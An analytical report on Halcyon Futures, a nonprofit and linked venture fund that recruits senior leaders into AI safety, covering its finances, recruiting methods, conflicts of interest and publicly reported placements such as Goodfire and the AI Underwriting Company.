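# Halcyon Futures' talent network and placement of AI safety leaders

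## What Halcyon Futures is and why it recruits leaders

Halcyon Futures is a California nonprofit that tries to bring experienced leaders from business, technology and public policy into AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, gives the group's mission as helping established leaders to "found new ambitious projects or take on senior roles" at existing organizations. Halcyon also makes grants, and an associated venture fund, Halcyon Ventures, buys stakes in companies.

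Halcyon's founder and chief executive, Mike McCormick, was previously a partner at GPV, a San Francisco venture capital firm with more than $1 billion under management, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. MATS is an AI safety fellowship program that pairs fellows with mentors, who in 2026 include McCormick and some of his colleagues.

Accounts differ on when Halcyon began. In *Halcyon Futures*, a profile on the startup-funding site Founder Lodge, McCormick gives the founding year as 2023. Fundable's investor database entry, also titled *Halcyon Futures*, gives 2022. The MATS biography describes McCormick as working on grants, investments and new projects "since 2022", which fits either date. The nonprofit's tax data begin in 2023, when it spent $141,458; a year later it spent $1.7 million. Most likely, McCormick started the work in 2022 and set up the nonprofit in 2023. In the Founder Lodge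 profile, McCormick also counts from 2023 in reporting that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organizations and companies "in two years". This tally is self-reported, and "help" could mean anything from minor to substantial support.

### A nonprofit and a fund

Grants to organizations were a small part of the nonprofit's budget in 2024, the one full year on record. Grantable lists three, which total $185,000, or about 11% of the year's spending: $100,000 to the Center for New Data, $65,000 to Clarity AI Research and $20,000 to Manifold for Charity. Pay for McCormick and the head of operations, Shelby Summerfield, came to another quarter. Grantable has no breakdown of the remaining $1.1 million or so, so any estimate of how much paid for work with prospective leaders would be a guess.

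Halcyon also funds programs run by others. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists Halcyon among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute does not say how much Halcyon contributed.

Halcyon Ventures, by contrast, invests for profit. *Mike Mccormick*, a career profile on a people-search site, dates McCormick's separate investing role to 2025, two or three years after the nonprofit started. Databases often confuse the two organizations. Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) lists Halcyon Ventures as an investor in Asymmetric Security, a British cybersecurity company that raised €3.6 million in January 2026. Founder Lodge lists a $4.2 million round for the same company in the same month, but under the nonprofit's name. Both figures are for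 the whole round, and neither listing states how much Halcyon contributed.

McCormick presents the order of the nonprofit and the fund as deliberate. Shaughnessy (2025), in the podcast interview *Mike McCormick*, sums up the model as "nonprofit first, fund second" and covers why venture capital was not enough to solve the problem. One possible reason is that a fund owes its investors a return, so it can back only companies that might become worth a lot. A nonprofit can pay for a research group that will never have a customer, or support someone who has not yet decided what to build. A fund has nothing to offer someone who would be most useful running a charity or working for a government.

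This arrangement creates a potential conflict of interest. The nonprofit may advise someone to join a company in which the fund owns shares, and the best advice for that person, or for AI safety, may not be best for the fund. There is no evidence that this has led Halcyon to steer anyone badly, but the same people work for both the nonprofit and the fund, according to their job titles.

### The people who deal with talent

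MATS lists the partners who mentor its fellows by first name only, as Mike, Nick and Charlie. Mike is Mike McCormick, and Nick is Nick Raushenbush, an operating partner. According to MATS's *Nick Raushenbush*, he co-founded the software company Shogun, helped it grow to 200 staff and has invested in more than 50 startups and early-stage funds. MATS's material does not give Charlie's surname.

Ross Matican, whose title is "Investor & Grantmaker", mentors alongside McCormick. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, Matican started as a technology reporter at *The Information*, then moved on to a marketing consultancy for AI startups and the venture firm Bessemer. At Halcyon, Matican works on investments and new organizations in cyber defense, biosecurity and the verification and control of advanced AI.

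None of these people has a recruiter's title, and their backgrounds are mostly in starting companies or investing in them. But Halcyon asks for fellows with at least five years in recruiting, executive search or similar work for one of its projects at MATS. The project involves matching people in Halcyon's contact database with openings.

What Halcyon does for a person can take several forms, and they are easy to run together:

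- A career grant is money paid to a person, before any organization exists, to explore a move into AI safety. (Invented example: a hospital executive receives six months' pay to find out where in the field she could be useful.)
- Incubation is help with starting an organization, in the form of early money, advice, introductions and sometimes a board member. (Invented example: the executive decides to found an institute that tests medical AI, and Halcyon pays the first salaries and introduces her to a technical co-founder.)
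- Talent matching means comparing a pool of known people with open roles or unfilled projects, then introducing those who fit. (Invented example: a research group needs a chief operating officer, and Halcyon searches its database and sends over two names.)
- A placement is a named person taking up a named leading or senior role, where a source credits Halcyon with a part in it. (Invented example: one of the two takes the job and writes publicly that Halcyon made the introduction.)

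The last definition requires public evidence of Halcyon's role as well as a job. If neither the new chief operating officer nor anyone else mentions Halcyon, outsiders can't count the placement, however much Halcyon did. Conversely, someone may publicly thank Halcyon for help that amounted to a single email.

### The case for recruiting leaders

Most programs that bring people into AI safety train researchers. Halcyon's approach makes sense only if the field is short of people who can start and run organizations.

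MATS, which has trained ten cohorts of researchers, now describes organizations in the field as "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling". It says there are more promising ideas than general managers to pursue them, and that funding is growing faster than the capacity to spend it well. In response, it opened a track for founders and field-builders (people who build the programs and institutions that a research field needs). Fellows spend ten weeks launching something new, and some stay on for another six to twelve months. MATS also faces this problem as an employer. Its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* describes a plan to double the organization's size by filling more than 40 full-time posts in a year.

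In November 2025, Ryan Kidd (2025) made a fuller version of the argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*, writing that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than the people who build organizations. Kidd argues that research roles tend to offer better pay and better access to advisers, so it makes sense for ambitious people to become researchers. Kidd also argues that the sceptical, risk-averse temperament that leads people to take AI catastrophe seriously seldom leads them to start companies. Yet in Kidd's view, a good founder multiplies the work of others, because each new organization can hire and train people whom the field would otherwise lose.

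Kidd puts the growth in the number of working researchers at a factor of about 1.25 a year, and wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At the present rate, it would grow about sixfold in that time (1.25⁸ ≈ 6). Growing tenfold would take an annual factor of about 1.33, and growing a hundredfold about 1.78. The present rate is therefore too low to reach even the lower target, though not by a huge margin.

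Applications to MATS, meanwhile, are growing by a factor of more than 1.25 a year. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* gives the growth factor for mentor applications as 1.5 a year in the version on the forum LessWrong and 2.2 in the version on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Kidd infers that the constraint is training programs and founders, but a gap between people applying and people at work could equally come from a lack of suitable applicants or from employers who are slow to hire.

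Kidd also has an interest in the matter. His website says that he co-leads MATS and advises both Halcyon Futures and Catalyze Impact, another incubator. The post recommends both incubators to would-be founders. It warns that Kidd, as a founder and field-builder, has an obvious conflict of interest and that many of its claims are "hot takes", but it doesn't mention his advisory roles, which the website does not date. Since MATS also hosts Halcyon's staff as mentors, the two main statements of the shortage come from people with ties to Halcyon and to each other. They are well placed to see the problem and may well be right, but their statements shouldn't count as two independent observations.

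### What founders need to know

The replies to Kidd's post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, were mixed, and several are directly relevant to a plan to bring in leaders from outside the field. One commenter would generally advise people to get some experience in the field before founding an organization, because founders constantly have to judge which work is worth doing, usually without a mentor, and may get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter was content for outsiders to team up with an experienced co-founder, but struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one experienced founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo, a well-known AI safety research group, had met that standard when it started.

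This is a serious difficulty for Halcyon, but one it could do something about. Someone who has scaled a software company knows how to hire and raise money but may have no idea which safety research is a dead end. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists introductions to co-founders among Halcyon's services. Those introductions would answer most of the objection if they reliably paired outsiders with people who know the field, but not if they paired one experienced executive with another.

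A related worry is that nonprofits in AI safety get poor feedback on whether their work is useful. An ordinary startup that makes something useless runs out of customers. As another commenter pointed out, a nonprofit in AI safety answers mainly to its funders, the big AI companies and its peers, and it can please all of them without making anything safer. Venture money doesn't fix this because, as a third commenter argued, few ideas in AI safety suit venture investors, and founders who look for one may settle on something that sounds good and achieves little. This supports McCormick's decision to begin with a nonprofit, but it is also a reason for caution about the fund.

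Persuading people to work on AI safety can also backfire. One commenter, who helped recruit people at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020, said their most obvious effect on any participant was that someone who had seemed uninterested in AI safety decided to work on it. A few months later, that participant took a job at OpenAI making models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. But recruiters who change someone's career through a few conversations have little control over what that person does next, and the consequences are greater with senior people, who may take a budget and staff with them.

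On the other side, one reader gave what may be the best reason to care about founders in particular. A new hire at an existing organization adds only the difference between their work and that of the next-best candidate, while a founder may be the reason the organization exists at all. The value added depends on what would have happened without the person, or without Halcyon's help. By that reasoning, incubating a new organization could be worth far more than filling a job at an old one, provided that the new organization is good and nobody else was about to start it.

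### The people already at the door

Kidd and MATS both write as though capable managers were hard to find, but some professionals with long careers in government, law, technology or operations have described on the EA Forum how hard it was to move into AI safety. They report months of applications, long work tests and almost no feedback. Some people on the hiring side support these accounts, describing screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as attendance at its events, more than professional competence. A commenter with more than twenty years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for this work. Employers report hundreds of applications for a single post, yet some posts stay open for months.

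If these accounts are typical, hiring practices cause part of the shortage. The managers exist, but employers can't judge their credentials or would rather leave a position unfilled than risk a bad hire.

There are reasons not to accept this argument fully. People who got in easily have less cause to complain, so the accounts probably lean towards failure. Some employers found that applicants with impressive résumés did poorly when given real tasks. Wanting a job in AI safety is also different from being able to build an organization from nothing, which is the ability Kidd has in mind. And not every employer is closed to outsiders. MATS, for example, advertised for a recruiting lead and said that a background in AI safety was "definitely not required". Kidd's figures do show that entry has become more competitive, since MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.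 But those applicants mainly wanted research training, so the drop is weak evidence about managers either way.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Halcyon describes itself as an organization that challenges accomplished leaders to take on the problems of advanced AI, which implies that willing leaders are scarce. If there are already more willing people than employers are hiring, persuading others to apply only adds to the number waiting. A recommendation from someone the employer trusts could help more, because the employer doesn't know how to judge the candidate's career. A career grant or incubation lets a newcomer avoid the hiring process. But an introduction helps only the person who gets it. It doesn't change how the employer hires, so an equally good candidate whom Halcyon has never met is no better off.

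## How Halcyon finds, supports and matches people

In Shaughnessy's 2025 interview, McCormick gave the fullest account of how Halcyon works with people. Halcyon meets someone senior who is worried about AI, helps them think through a career change, sometimes pays them while they make it, and introduces them to people who could help. The person then starts an organization or takes a job at an existing one. Not everyone goes through every step, and some people have already started a company when they come to Halcyon.

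### Meeting people

Halcyon looks for people who have founded big companies, run large teams or held very senior posts in government or academia. McCormick thinks the field has been losing such people soon after they first encounter it. He gives the example of a 40-year-old who has run a company, goes to an AI safety conference, finds that everyone is about 23 and "a little quirky", and drifts away. He also thinks people seldom make an unusual career move until they see someone they respect make it, so Halcyon tries to introduce newcomers to people of similar standing.

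At one retreat, Halcyon brought together about 20 leaders from AI and AI security and drew a grid on the floor. One axis ran from slowing AI down to speeding it up, and the other from centralizing it to decentralizing it. Guests had to stand where they thought the world should be. McCormick wants to back projects that would be worth doing wherever someone stands on the grid. A stockpile of protective equipment for the next pandemic, which he says Halcyon is working on, would probably qualify.

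Other events are more casual, such as an open bar Halcyon once paid for in New York. Fifteen people came, and guests could bring a friend or two. Staff also speak at other people's events. In July 2026 Matican was on the panel at *Building AI Resilience*, an evening event where the hosts, NYC AI Governance & Safety, approved each registration.

Halcyon may also want to find people its staff have never met. MATS lists "social listening for network building" among its suggested projects for fellows in 2026. Social listening usually means tracking what people post publicly online, and there is no sign yet that anyone has built such a tool for Halcyon. Halcyon has not made public how it chooses its retreat guests or how many people it turns down.

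### Advice and career grants

According to Granted AI, Halcyon has advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety. That figure could include anything from a single phone call to a year of regular conversations. McCormick's examples suggest that the conversations start with basic questions, such as whether to found a company, found a nonprofit or take a few months to think. He says he doesn't mind whether someone starts a company, so long as they do something ambitious that makes the world more secure. People make their own choice, but outsiders can't see what Halcyon recommends or why.

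Most people Halcyon works with never receive a career grant, McCormick says, because they are already well off or can change jobs quickly. A grant is likely to be most useful to someone with a demanding job and no clear plan. Funders usually want a proposal, and a chief executive has little time to write one. A career grant pays for the time to work out what to propose. Eric Ho, who later co-founded the AI company Goodfire, was still running another business when Halcyon offered grants to him and a colleague, and he found his idea only after leaving.

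Paying someone before they have a plan means relying on your judgment of the person, so their motives matter a great deal. McCormick judges motives partly by whether people have made "expensive choices", such as leaving a prestigious, well-paid career. A career grant reduces the financial sacrifice of leaving, so Halcyon can infer a little less about the person from that decision. The effect may be small if the grant is far below an executive's salary, but Halcyon hasn't disclosed the amounts.

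Halcyon also hasn't disclosed how many career grants it has made, who approves them or what recipients owe in return. It would be especially useful to know whether a grant gives Halcyon Ventures any right to invest in a company that comes out of it.

### Introductions

McCormick thinks introductions are probably the most important thing Halcyon offers. His examples are a founder who sold a company to Google for half a billion dollars, a partner at a leading venture firm and a billionaire who is becoming a prominent donor in the field. All of them could reassure a newcomer, and some could provide money. But none is an obvious source of knowledge about safety research, which is what outsiders most need, judging by the replies to Kidd's post. The retreats may help with this, since Halcyon has used at least one to introduce newcomers to leading AI researchers.

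McCormick also offers to introduce people to a co-founder, which confirms a service Granted AI lists. But he gives no example of a pair who met this way. Ho's co-founder was the colleague who received the other grant.

Even less information is available about how Halcyon introduces people to employers. McCormick talks almost entirely about founders, although the nonprofit's stated mission also covers senior roles at existing organizations. It isn't clear how Halcyon hears about openings, whether it puts forward one candidate or several, or whether anyone pays for the service.

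### Starting an organization

Nonprofit founders can get a founding grant from Halcyon, while company founders can get money from Halcyon Ventures, which aims to be their first investor. According to Granted AI, Halcyon also provides operational support and participates on the board.

McCormick makes Halcyon Ventures' investment decisions alone, without an investment committee. At GPV, he says, persuading a company's chief executive was about 20% of the work on a deal, and persuading the firm's investment committee was the other 80%. When he is unsure, he consults Halcyon Ventures' advisory board, whose members include people who lead alignment research at Anthropic and run cybersecurity at Google DeepMind. He doesn't say who approves the nonprofit's founding grants.

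McCormick first looks for a reason why a founder can succeed with an idea that 25 other people will also have had. For a company building data centers that can withstand foreign spies, he would much rather back someone with 20 years in US intelligence than a 25-year-old former product manager. He also looks for commitment to the mission, which is harder to judge because good founders learn what investors want to hear. He likes to see past sacrifices and an interest in keeping a company true to its purpose as it grows, for instance by appointing independent directors who care about its effects on society. But he admits that his judgment often comes down to "the vibe".

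Knowing someone longer should make that judgment more reliable. Halcyon knew some founders for more than a year before investing in them, and McCormick calls the timing "totally bespoke". But only a quarter to a third of the fund's investments began with the nonprofit's career support. For the rest, McCormick often has to decide much faster.

### The 2026 MATS stream

Halcyon doesn't appear to run its own fellowship. The closest thing is its stream (a group of projects under one set of mentors) in the autumn 2026 MATS program, which ran from September 28 to December 4. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a two-stage application in which candidates apply to broad tracks, and those who advance then choose streams.

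Halcyon wanted two kinds of fellows. Technical fellows would build any product or organization they chose in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity. Generalists would focus on talent matching. They would go through "thousands of individuals in our CRM", Halcyon's contact database, and work out who might suit its portfolio companies or other priorities in its network.

The generalists needed at least five years of experience in recruiting or similar work, an understanding of how startups work, and comfort with CRM software and AI tools. Halcyon considered it a major plus if they knew one of its fields well enough to read profiles credibly and hold a serious conversation with a portfolio company. This suggests that fellows would find out what companies needed as well as sort through the database.

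They would have had to work largely on their own. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* gives the schedule as one 45-minute meeting every other week, or less than four hours over ten weeks. MATS tells its fellows in general to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Halcyon did offer extra meetings when needed and a shared Slack channel. Matican was to lead the stream, with McCormick and Charlie Petty, a venture partner.

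The pay was low for an experienced recruiter. MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours offered between $136,000 and $176,000 a year for a similar job in San Francisco, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, which required no recruiting experience. A ten-week fellowship isn't a permanent job, and someone who badly wanted to enter the field might accept MATS's terms, but the terms probably narrowed the choice of candidates.

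It isn't clear whether anyone took up the talent-matching project. Neither MATS nor Halcyon appears to have named a fellow in the stream, reported how many profiles were processed or announced a match. The program has only just ended, so results may still appear, perhaps from fellows who stay on. For now, the stream is evidence of what Halcyon wants to do with its contacts, but not that anyone got a job through them. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* doesn't list Halcyon among the founding and field-building mentors for winter 2027, though an organization could skip a round for many reasons.

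### How other organizations match people

Halcyon is one of several organizations trying to get capable people into AI safety. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers. Constellation, a nonprofit with a research center in Berkeley, places people in jobs and supports founders. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has made an open call for founders in *We want the world's top talent at the helm*.

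| Organization | Whom it looks for | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | Senior people from business, government and academia | McCormick for investments; not public for grants and introductions | Donors fund the nonprofit; investors fund the venture fund |
| 80,000 Hours | Candidates for a role that an employer describes | A headhunter makes the shortlist; the employer hires | Career support is free; any fee for employers is not public |
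| Constellation | People for roles across AI safety, including those in its own programs | Staff suggest matches; the employer hires | Not public |
| Coefficient Giving | Founders of new projects | Its own staff | Coefficient Giving funds the projects |

80,000 Hours starts with a vacancy, which a headhunter discusses with the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes. The headhunter then uses AI to search a database of more than 16,000 people, reads through the top 100 to 300 and sends on the best. In one quarter of 2026, the service ran 187 searches for 79 organizations, and hiring managers contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, but it counts only a little over 40 placements since 2025. This suggests that an appointment may take dozens of approaches to candidates, though the comparison is rough because that quarter was unusually busy and hiring takes time. If Halcyon's introductions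 work at all similarly, many of them could still lead to few placements.

Coefficient Giving sometimes starts with a project. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) explains that its staff work out what organization the field lacks, look for a suitable founder, persuade that person to take the money, and then reshape the project around the founder's strengths. The funder is also launching a talent scout program and offers an unspecified bounty for successful founder referrals. (The $5,000 reward in the post is for helping it hire a recruiter.) Its more structured program, the *Navigators Incubator*, trains leaders in cohorts.

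Constellation has ready access to many potential candidates. More than 200 people a week use its workspace, according to Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, and its staff help people from its research programs find full-time jobs.

Halcyon usually starts with a person, and the project or job comes later. This suits an executive who wants to help but doesn't yet know how, though it also makes failure harder to spot. 80,000 Hours can see whether an employer filled a vacancy, and Coefficient Giving can see whether the missing organization now exists. If someone spends a year talking to Halcyon and then stays in their old job, it's unclear whether Halcyon wasted its time or saved them from a bad move.

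### Conflicts of interest

The conflict between the nonprofit's advice and the fund's holdings would have arisen routinely in the MATS project, since fellows were to look for people who suited Halcyon's portfolio companies. A good executive can increase a company's value, and with it the value of the fund's stake.

McCormick compares the nonprofit to a venture fund's "platform team", the staff who help the fund's companies with things like hiring and finding customers. On this view, sending talented people to portfolio companies is part of the nonprofit's job. That could be good for AI safety if they would be most useful there. But the nonprofit would then be using donations to support a service to investors who hope to make a profit.

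Halcyon's published replies are only partial. McCormick says he has no preference between companies and nonprofits, which is reassuring about his motives, but he also says the fund aims to invest first if someone does start a company. He describes all the fund's investors as "super mission aligned", which may reduce the pressure to put profit first. The advisory board gives him a second opinion on investments, but there is no indication that it reviews career advice, and some of its members work for AI companies that could buy from or invest in the companies Halcyon backs.

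Halcyon should know its own portfolio unusually well, and a recommendation based on a year of working with a founder is more useful than one based on a job advertisement. But a candidate can't easily tell whether Halcyon favors a company because it knows the company or because it owns part of it. Telling candidates about any stake would help, and Halcyon may already do this privately. Publishing the share of introductions that go to portfolio companies would let outsiders judge too. Halcyon doesn't appear to have published that figure or a conflict-of-interest policy for its matching.

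### People outside the network

A private database can match only the people in it. 80,000 Hours has 16,000 candidates in its database, but De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that roughly half the people employers eventually hire for the roles it works on were never in that database. Halcyon has "thousands" of people on file. It may cover senior leaders better than that comparison suggests, since there are fewer of them, but it could easily also miss half of the best candidates.

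80,000 Hours is trying to fix this by hiring someone to broaden its database, partly through data-sharing agreements with fellowships. It wants those agreements to be lawful and consistent with what participants expect. Halcyon has no public equivalent, and it isn't clear whether people in its CRM know they are there.

Some of the people Halcyon misses may need help most, such as experienced professionals who have struggled to get into the field. Halcyon might consider some of them too junior, and others may never have met anyone who could introduce them.

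The network is partly closed by design, because its appeal to senior people depends on whom they will meet there. But when guests bring in other guests, the newcomers are likely to come from the same companies and social circles. Judging founders by "the vibe" could narrow the network further by favoring those who resemble the people already in it. McCormick concedes that this approach sounds "unscientific and maybe even unfair".

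McCormick ended the interview by inviting talented listeners to get in touch. Coefficient Giving goes further, with a public form for founders it wouldn't otherwise meet and a description of what happens after they submit it, though it warns that it won't answer everyone.

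## Publicly reported placements and what they show

Three people fit the definition of a placement, and all three left other work to start a company. Eric Ho and, almost certainly, Dan Balsam went from a recruiting startup to the AI company Goodfire. Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, started a company that insures AI systems. McCormick credited Halcyon in each case in an interview with Shaughnessy, whose firm, Delphi, published it on October 9, 2025. Nobody appears to have publicly named an executive who joined an existing organization through a Halcyon introduction.

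Halcyon's other known links are board seats and investments, which are not placements. When McCormick joins a board, he isn't placing anyone else in a job, and a fund can invest in a company whose founders it never advised.

### Goodfire

Ho founded and ran RippleMatch, a recruiting company backed by Goldman Sachs. McCormick says Ho became worried about advanced AI around 2022 or 2023. Halcyon asked whether he would quit if it gave career grants to him and RippleMatch's head of AI. Ho said yes, spoke to his board and left. Halcyon then held a retreat where the two met leading AI researchers and other founders. They came across mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output, and started Goodfire to build tools for it.

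McCormick doesn't name the colleague, but Balsam fits the description. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, says Balsam was RippleMatch's founding engineer and led its machine learning team before becoming Goodfire's chief technology officer. Goodfire announced that funding on August 15, 2024, so both had moved by then.

The company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He was the kind of partner that critics of outside founders ask for, one who knows the research. It isn't clear how much credit Halcyon can take for this, because Goodfire's announcements don't explain how the three met. They may have met through Halcyon's retreat, or through South Park Commons, a San Francisco community and investment fund for people working out what to build. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes months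 of work in a windowless room there, and South Park Commons invested in all three of Goodfire's announced rounds.

The career grants are hard to find in Halcyon's accounts. They must have been made before August 2024, probably in 2023 or 2024, but the three grants that Grantable lists for those years all went to organizations. Someone else may have paid, the nonprofit may have recorded the money as another kind of expense, or Grantable may leave out grants to individuals. If the nonprofit did pay in 2023, the sums were modest. According to Lucidodata, another summary of its tax filings, the nonprofit spent about $71,000 that year on the chief executive's pay and some $70,000 on everything else.

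The investment is also a little puzzling. McCormick says "we invested in the seed", but that round closed in 2024 and McCormick's people-search profile dates the venture fund to 2025. The profile lists Goodfire among "investments from HV and previous investments", so McCormick may have invested personally or through an earlier vehicle. Halcyon isn't among the seven investment firms Deng names in the round, though the announcement also mentions unnamed individual investors. Goodfire's two later funding announcements don't mention Halcyon either. These omissions are only weak evidence against McCormick's account, since funding announcements usually name big investors and seldom mention people who helped a founder leave a job.

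McCormick's account is specific and firsthand. He says Ho was undecided, the offer came before the resignation, and the idea came after the retreat. If that order is right, Halcyon probably changed what Ho did, or at least when he did it. But McCormick also chose which story to tell. Shaughnessy, who had met McCormick through the head of Mythos Ventures, another investor in Goodfire's seed round, replied that the example "validates the model", but one success isn't enough to do that. The interview has no example of someone who took a career grant, left a good job and built nothing, and without knowing how many such people there are, we can't tell how often the model works.

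### The AI Underwriting Company

Kvist's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), audits AI agents and insures the businesses that sell or use them. If an agent fails and causes a loss, the insurance covers the liability. Safer systems get better terms, which gives the seller a reason to fix problems before the customer finds them. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company launched publicly on July 23, 2025, with a $15 million seed round led by the investor Nat Friedman.

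McCormick says Halcyon gave Kvist a career grant while he was "figuring out his next move" and later invested in the company. Kvist had already been tinkering with insurance. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by Emergence, one of the company's investors, gives 2024 as the founding year, so Halcyon probably made the grant that year or earlier.

Kvist had been the first person Anthropic hired to work on products and sales, and by July 2025 he sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. One co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and before that a McKinsey partner working with insurers, according to Reinsurance News. The other, Brandon Wang, had founded a consumer underwriting business.

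This makes AIUC a good example of a founding team that combines knowledge of AI with knowledge of another industry, but a weaker example of Halcyon bringing in someone the field would otherwise have missed. With his contacts, Kvist could probably have found money and co-founders elsewhere. He did find other backers, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and, according to Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Cosmos Ventures. The grant may have given him time to test the idea properly, but McCormick doesn't say what Kvist would have done without it.

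### Transluce

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. It launched in October 2024 under Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT. McCormick's people-search profile lists him as a board member from 2024, and Transluce's *Our Purpose* thanks Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences, among others, for their support.

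That acknowledgment is valuable because it comes from the organization Halcyon helped, but it doesn't include the date or type of support. Halcyon offers new organizations both money and a board member, so it may well have been involved from the start. But Steinhardt already led research in the field, and there is no report that Halcyon persuaded either founder to start the lab. On present evidence, Halcyon's role at Transluce consists of a board seat and some financial or practical support.

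The tax data are inconclusive. Grantable lists no 2024 grant to Transluce under that name. Clarity AI Research, one of the three grant recipients, could conceivably be the same lab under another legal name, but Grantable doesn't connect them.

Counting Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as a Halcyon placement would be guesswork. He seems to fit the kind of hire Halcyon exists to arrange, having led a US government center for AI standards and worked on AI policy in the White House, Congress and the Department of Defense. But in a fundraising appeal on the grants site Manifund, Transluce describes his career at some length and doesn't mention Halcyon. McCormick's place on the board might have helped with the hire, or McCormick might have first heard of Stosz after the job was filled.

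### The rest of the portfolio

The Granted AI directory includes Fathom, a nonprofit working on AI governance, in Halcyon's portfolio, along with Andon Labs and Archia. It gives no founder, date or description of the help for any of them. It also lists Transluce and Fathom among the companies backed by Halcyon Ventures, which can't be quite right because both are nonprofits and have no shares to sell. The directory has probably merged the grants and the investments, so a listing shows only that some connection exists.

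Tech.eu's listing for Asymmetric Security has nothing about how its founders came to start it. Fundable lists Red Queen Bio only as an investment, and McCormick's people-search profile also lists Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi as investments.

Some of these founders may have had unreported career help. Granted AI reports 13 or more portfolio companies. If McCormick's share of a quarter to a third holds for them, three or four began with career support. Goodfire and AIUC would be two of these, so the public cases may cover around half. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different dates and Granted AI's count may include nonprofits.

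The publicly reported placements may omit at least one notable case. The spy-resistant data-center company in McCormick's account of how he picks founders is a real investment, and the company was still operating in secret in October 2025. He says its founders roughly match the intelligence veteran in his example. If Halcyon helped them make the move, they would be a better example of recruiting senior outsiders than Kvist. But McCormick didn't name the company or its founders, or say whether they had received career support.

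| Person or organization | What changed | Halcyon's reported part | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Ho | RippleMatch founder became Goodfire's chief executive by August 2024 | Career grant, retreat and investment, says McCormick | Founder supported before launch |
| Dan Balsam | RippleMatch engineering leader became Goodfire's chief technology officer by August 2024 | The same, if he is the colleague McCormick describes | Founder supported before launch |
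| Rune Kvist | Former Anthropic employee co-founded AIUC in 2024 | Career grant and investment, says McCormick | Founder supported before launch |
| Transluce | McCormick joined the board in 2024 | Support of an unstated kind, says Transluce | Board seat |
| Asymmetric Security, Red Queen Bio | No move reported | Investment, say Tech.eu and Fundable | Investment only |
| Fathom, Andon Labs, Archia | No move reported | Portfolio listing by Granted AI | Unclear |

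### Executives hired into existing organizations

The table lists no hires made through an introduction, although such hires are half of the nonprofit's stated mission. The closest example is an anecdote McCormick tells in his interview while discussing something else. A very senior person had recently left one of the big AI companies and was choosing between another of them and a leadership role at a mid-sized startup. So McCormick talks to people who are deciding between executive jobs, but he doesn't say whether he influenced this person's choice or knew the employers.

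Such hires would naturally get little publicity. A founder who raises money issues a press release and goes on podcasts, while a new chief operating officer is just listed on a staff page. Few people announce who introduced them to their employer, and a recruiter who did so without permission would soon lose the trust of both the employer and the hire. The three known placements probably reflect which moves get publicity more than how Halcyon spends its time.

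Still, Halcyon could publish the number of its placements without publishing names, as 80,000 Hours does. Halcyon has not published such a count, so its work for existing employers is an aim with no reported results.

All three people Halcyon is known to have placed founded companies that McCormick says Halcyon invested in. Given Halcyon's conflict of interest, a public example of someone it helped into a nonprofit or government job would be especially informative.

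### Where the totals come from

Halcyon's overall figures are much larger than the list of named cases. They come in three versions:

| Source | Date | New organizations | People advised | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick, in Shaughnessy's interview | October 2025 | 16 | No figure | About $250 million |
| McCormick's profile on Founder Lodge | Undated, probably late 2025 or 2026 | More than 20 | No figure | More than $300 million |
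| Granted AI | Undated, probably 2026 | 20 | More than 100 | More than $350 million |

The interview and the Founder Lodge profile are in McCormick's own words. Granted AI's figures seem to come from Halcyon's publicity, but the directory cites no source for them. Only Granted AI gives the number of people advised. All three versions describe a two-year period, but the totals keep rising, so either the versions cover different two-year periods or someone updated the totals without changing the stated period.

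The sources describe Halcyon's role differently. In the interview, McCormick says "we've started" 16 organizations. According to his profile, Halcyon helped founders launch them, and according to Granted AI, Halcyon incubated them. "Started" is a strong word for Goodfire, which Ho, Balsam and McGrath founded. McCormick described Halcyon's team at the time as himself and two others. Three people probably couldn't give serious help to all 16 organizations over two years while also advising a hundred people and running a fund.

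A single company can make up much of Halcyon's $350 million total. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025 (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in early 2026, or $207 million altogether. Goodfire accounts for 59% of Halcyon's total if that total includes all three rounds, and 16% ($57 million) if it leaves out the last one.

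The second reading is more likely. In October 2025, before Goodfire's $150 million round, McCormick put the total at about $250 million. At most $57 million of that was Goodfire's, so the other organizations must already have raised about $193 million. Adding all three Goodfire rounds to that gives $400 million, which someone would probably not describe as "over $350 million". This assumes that McCormick and Granted AI counted the same things and that McCormick's rounded figure was close to the actual total.

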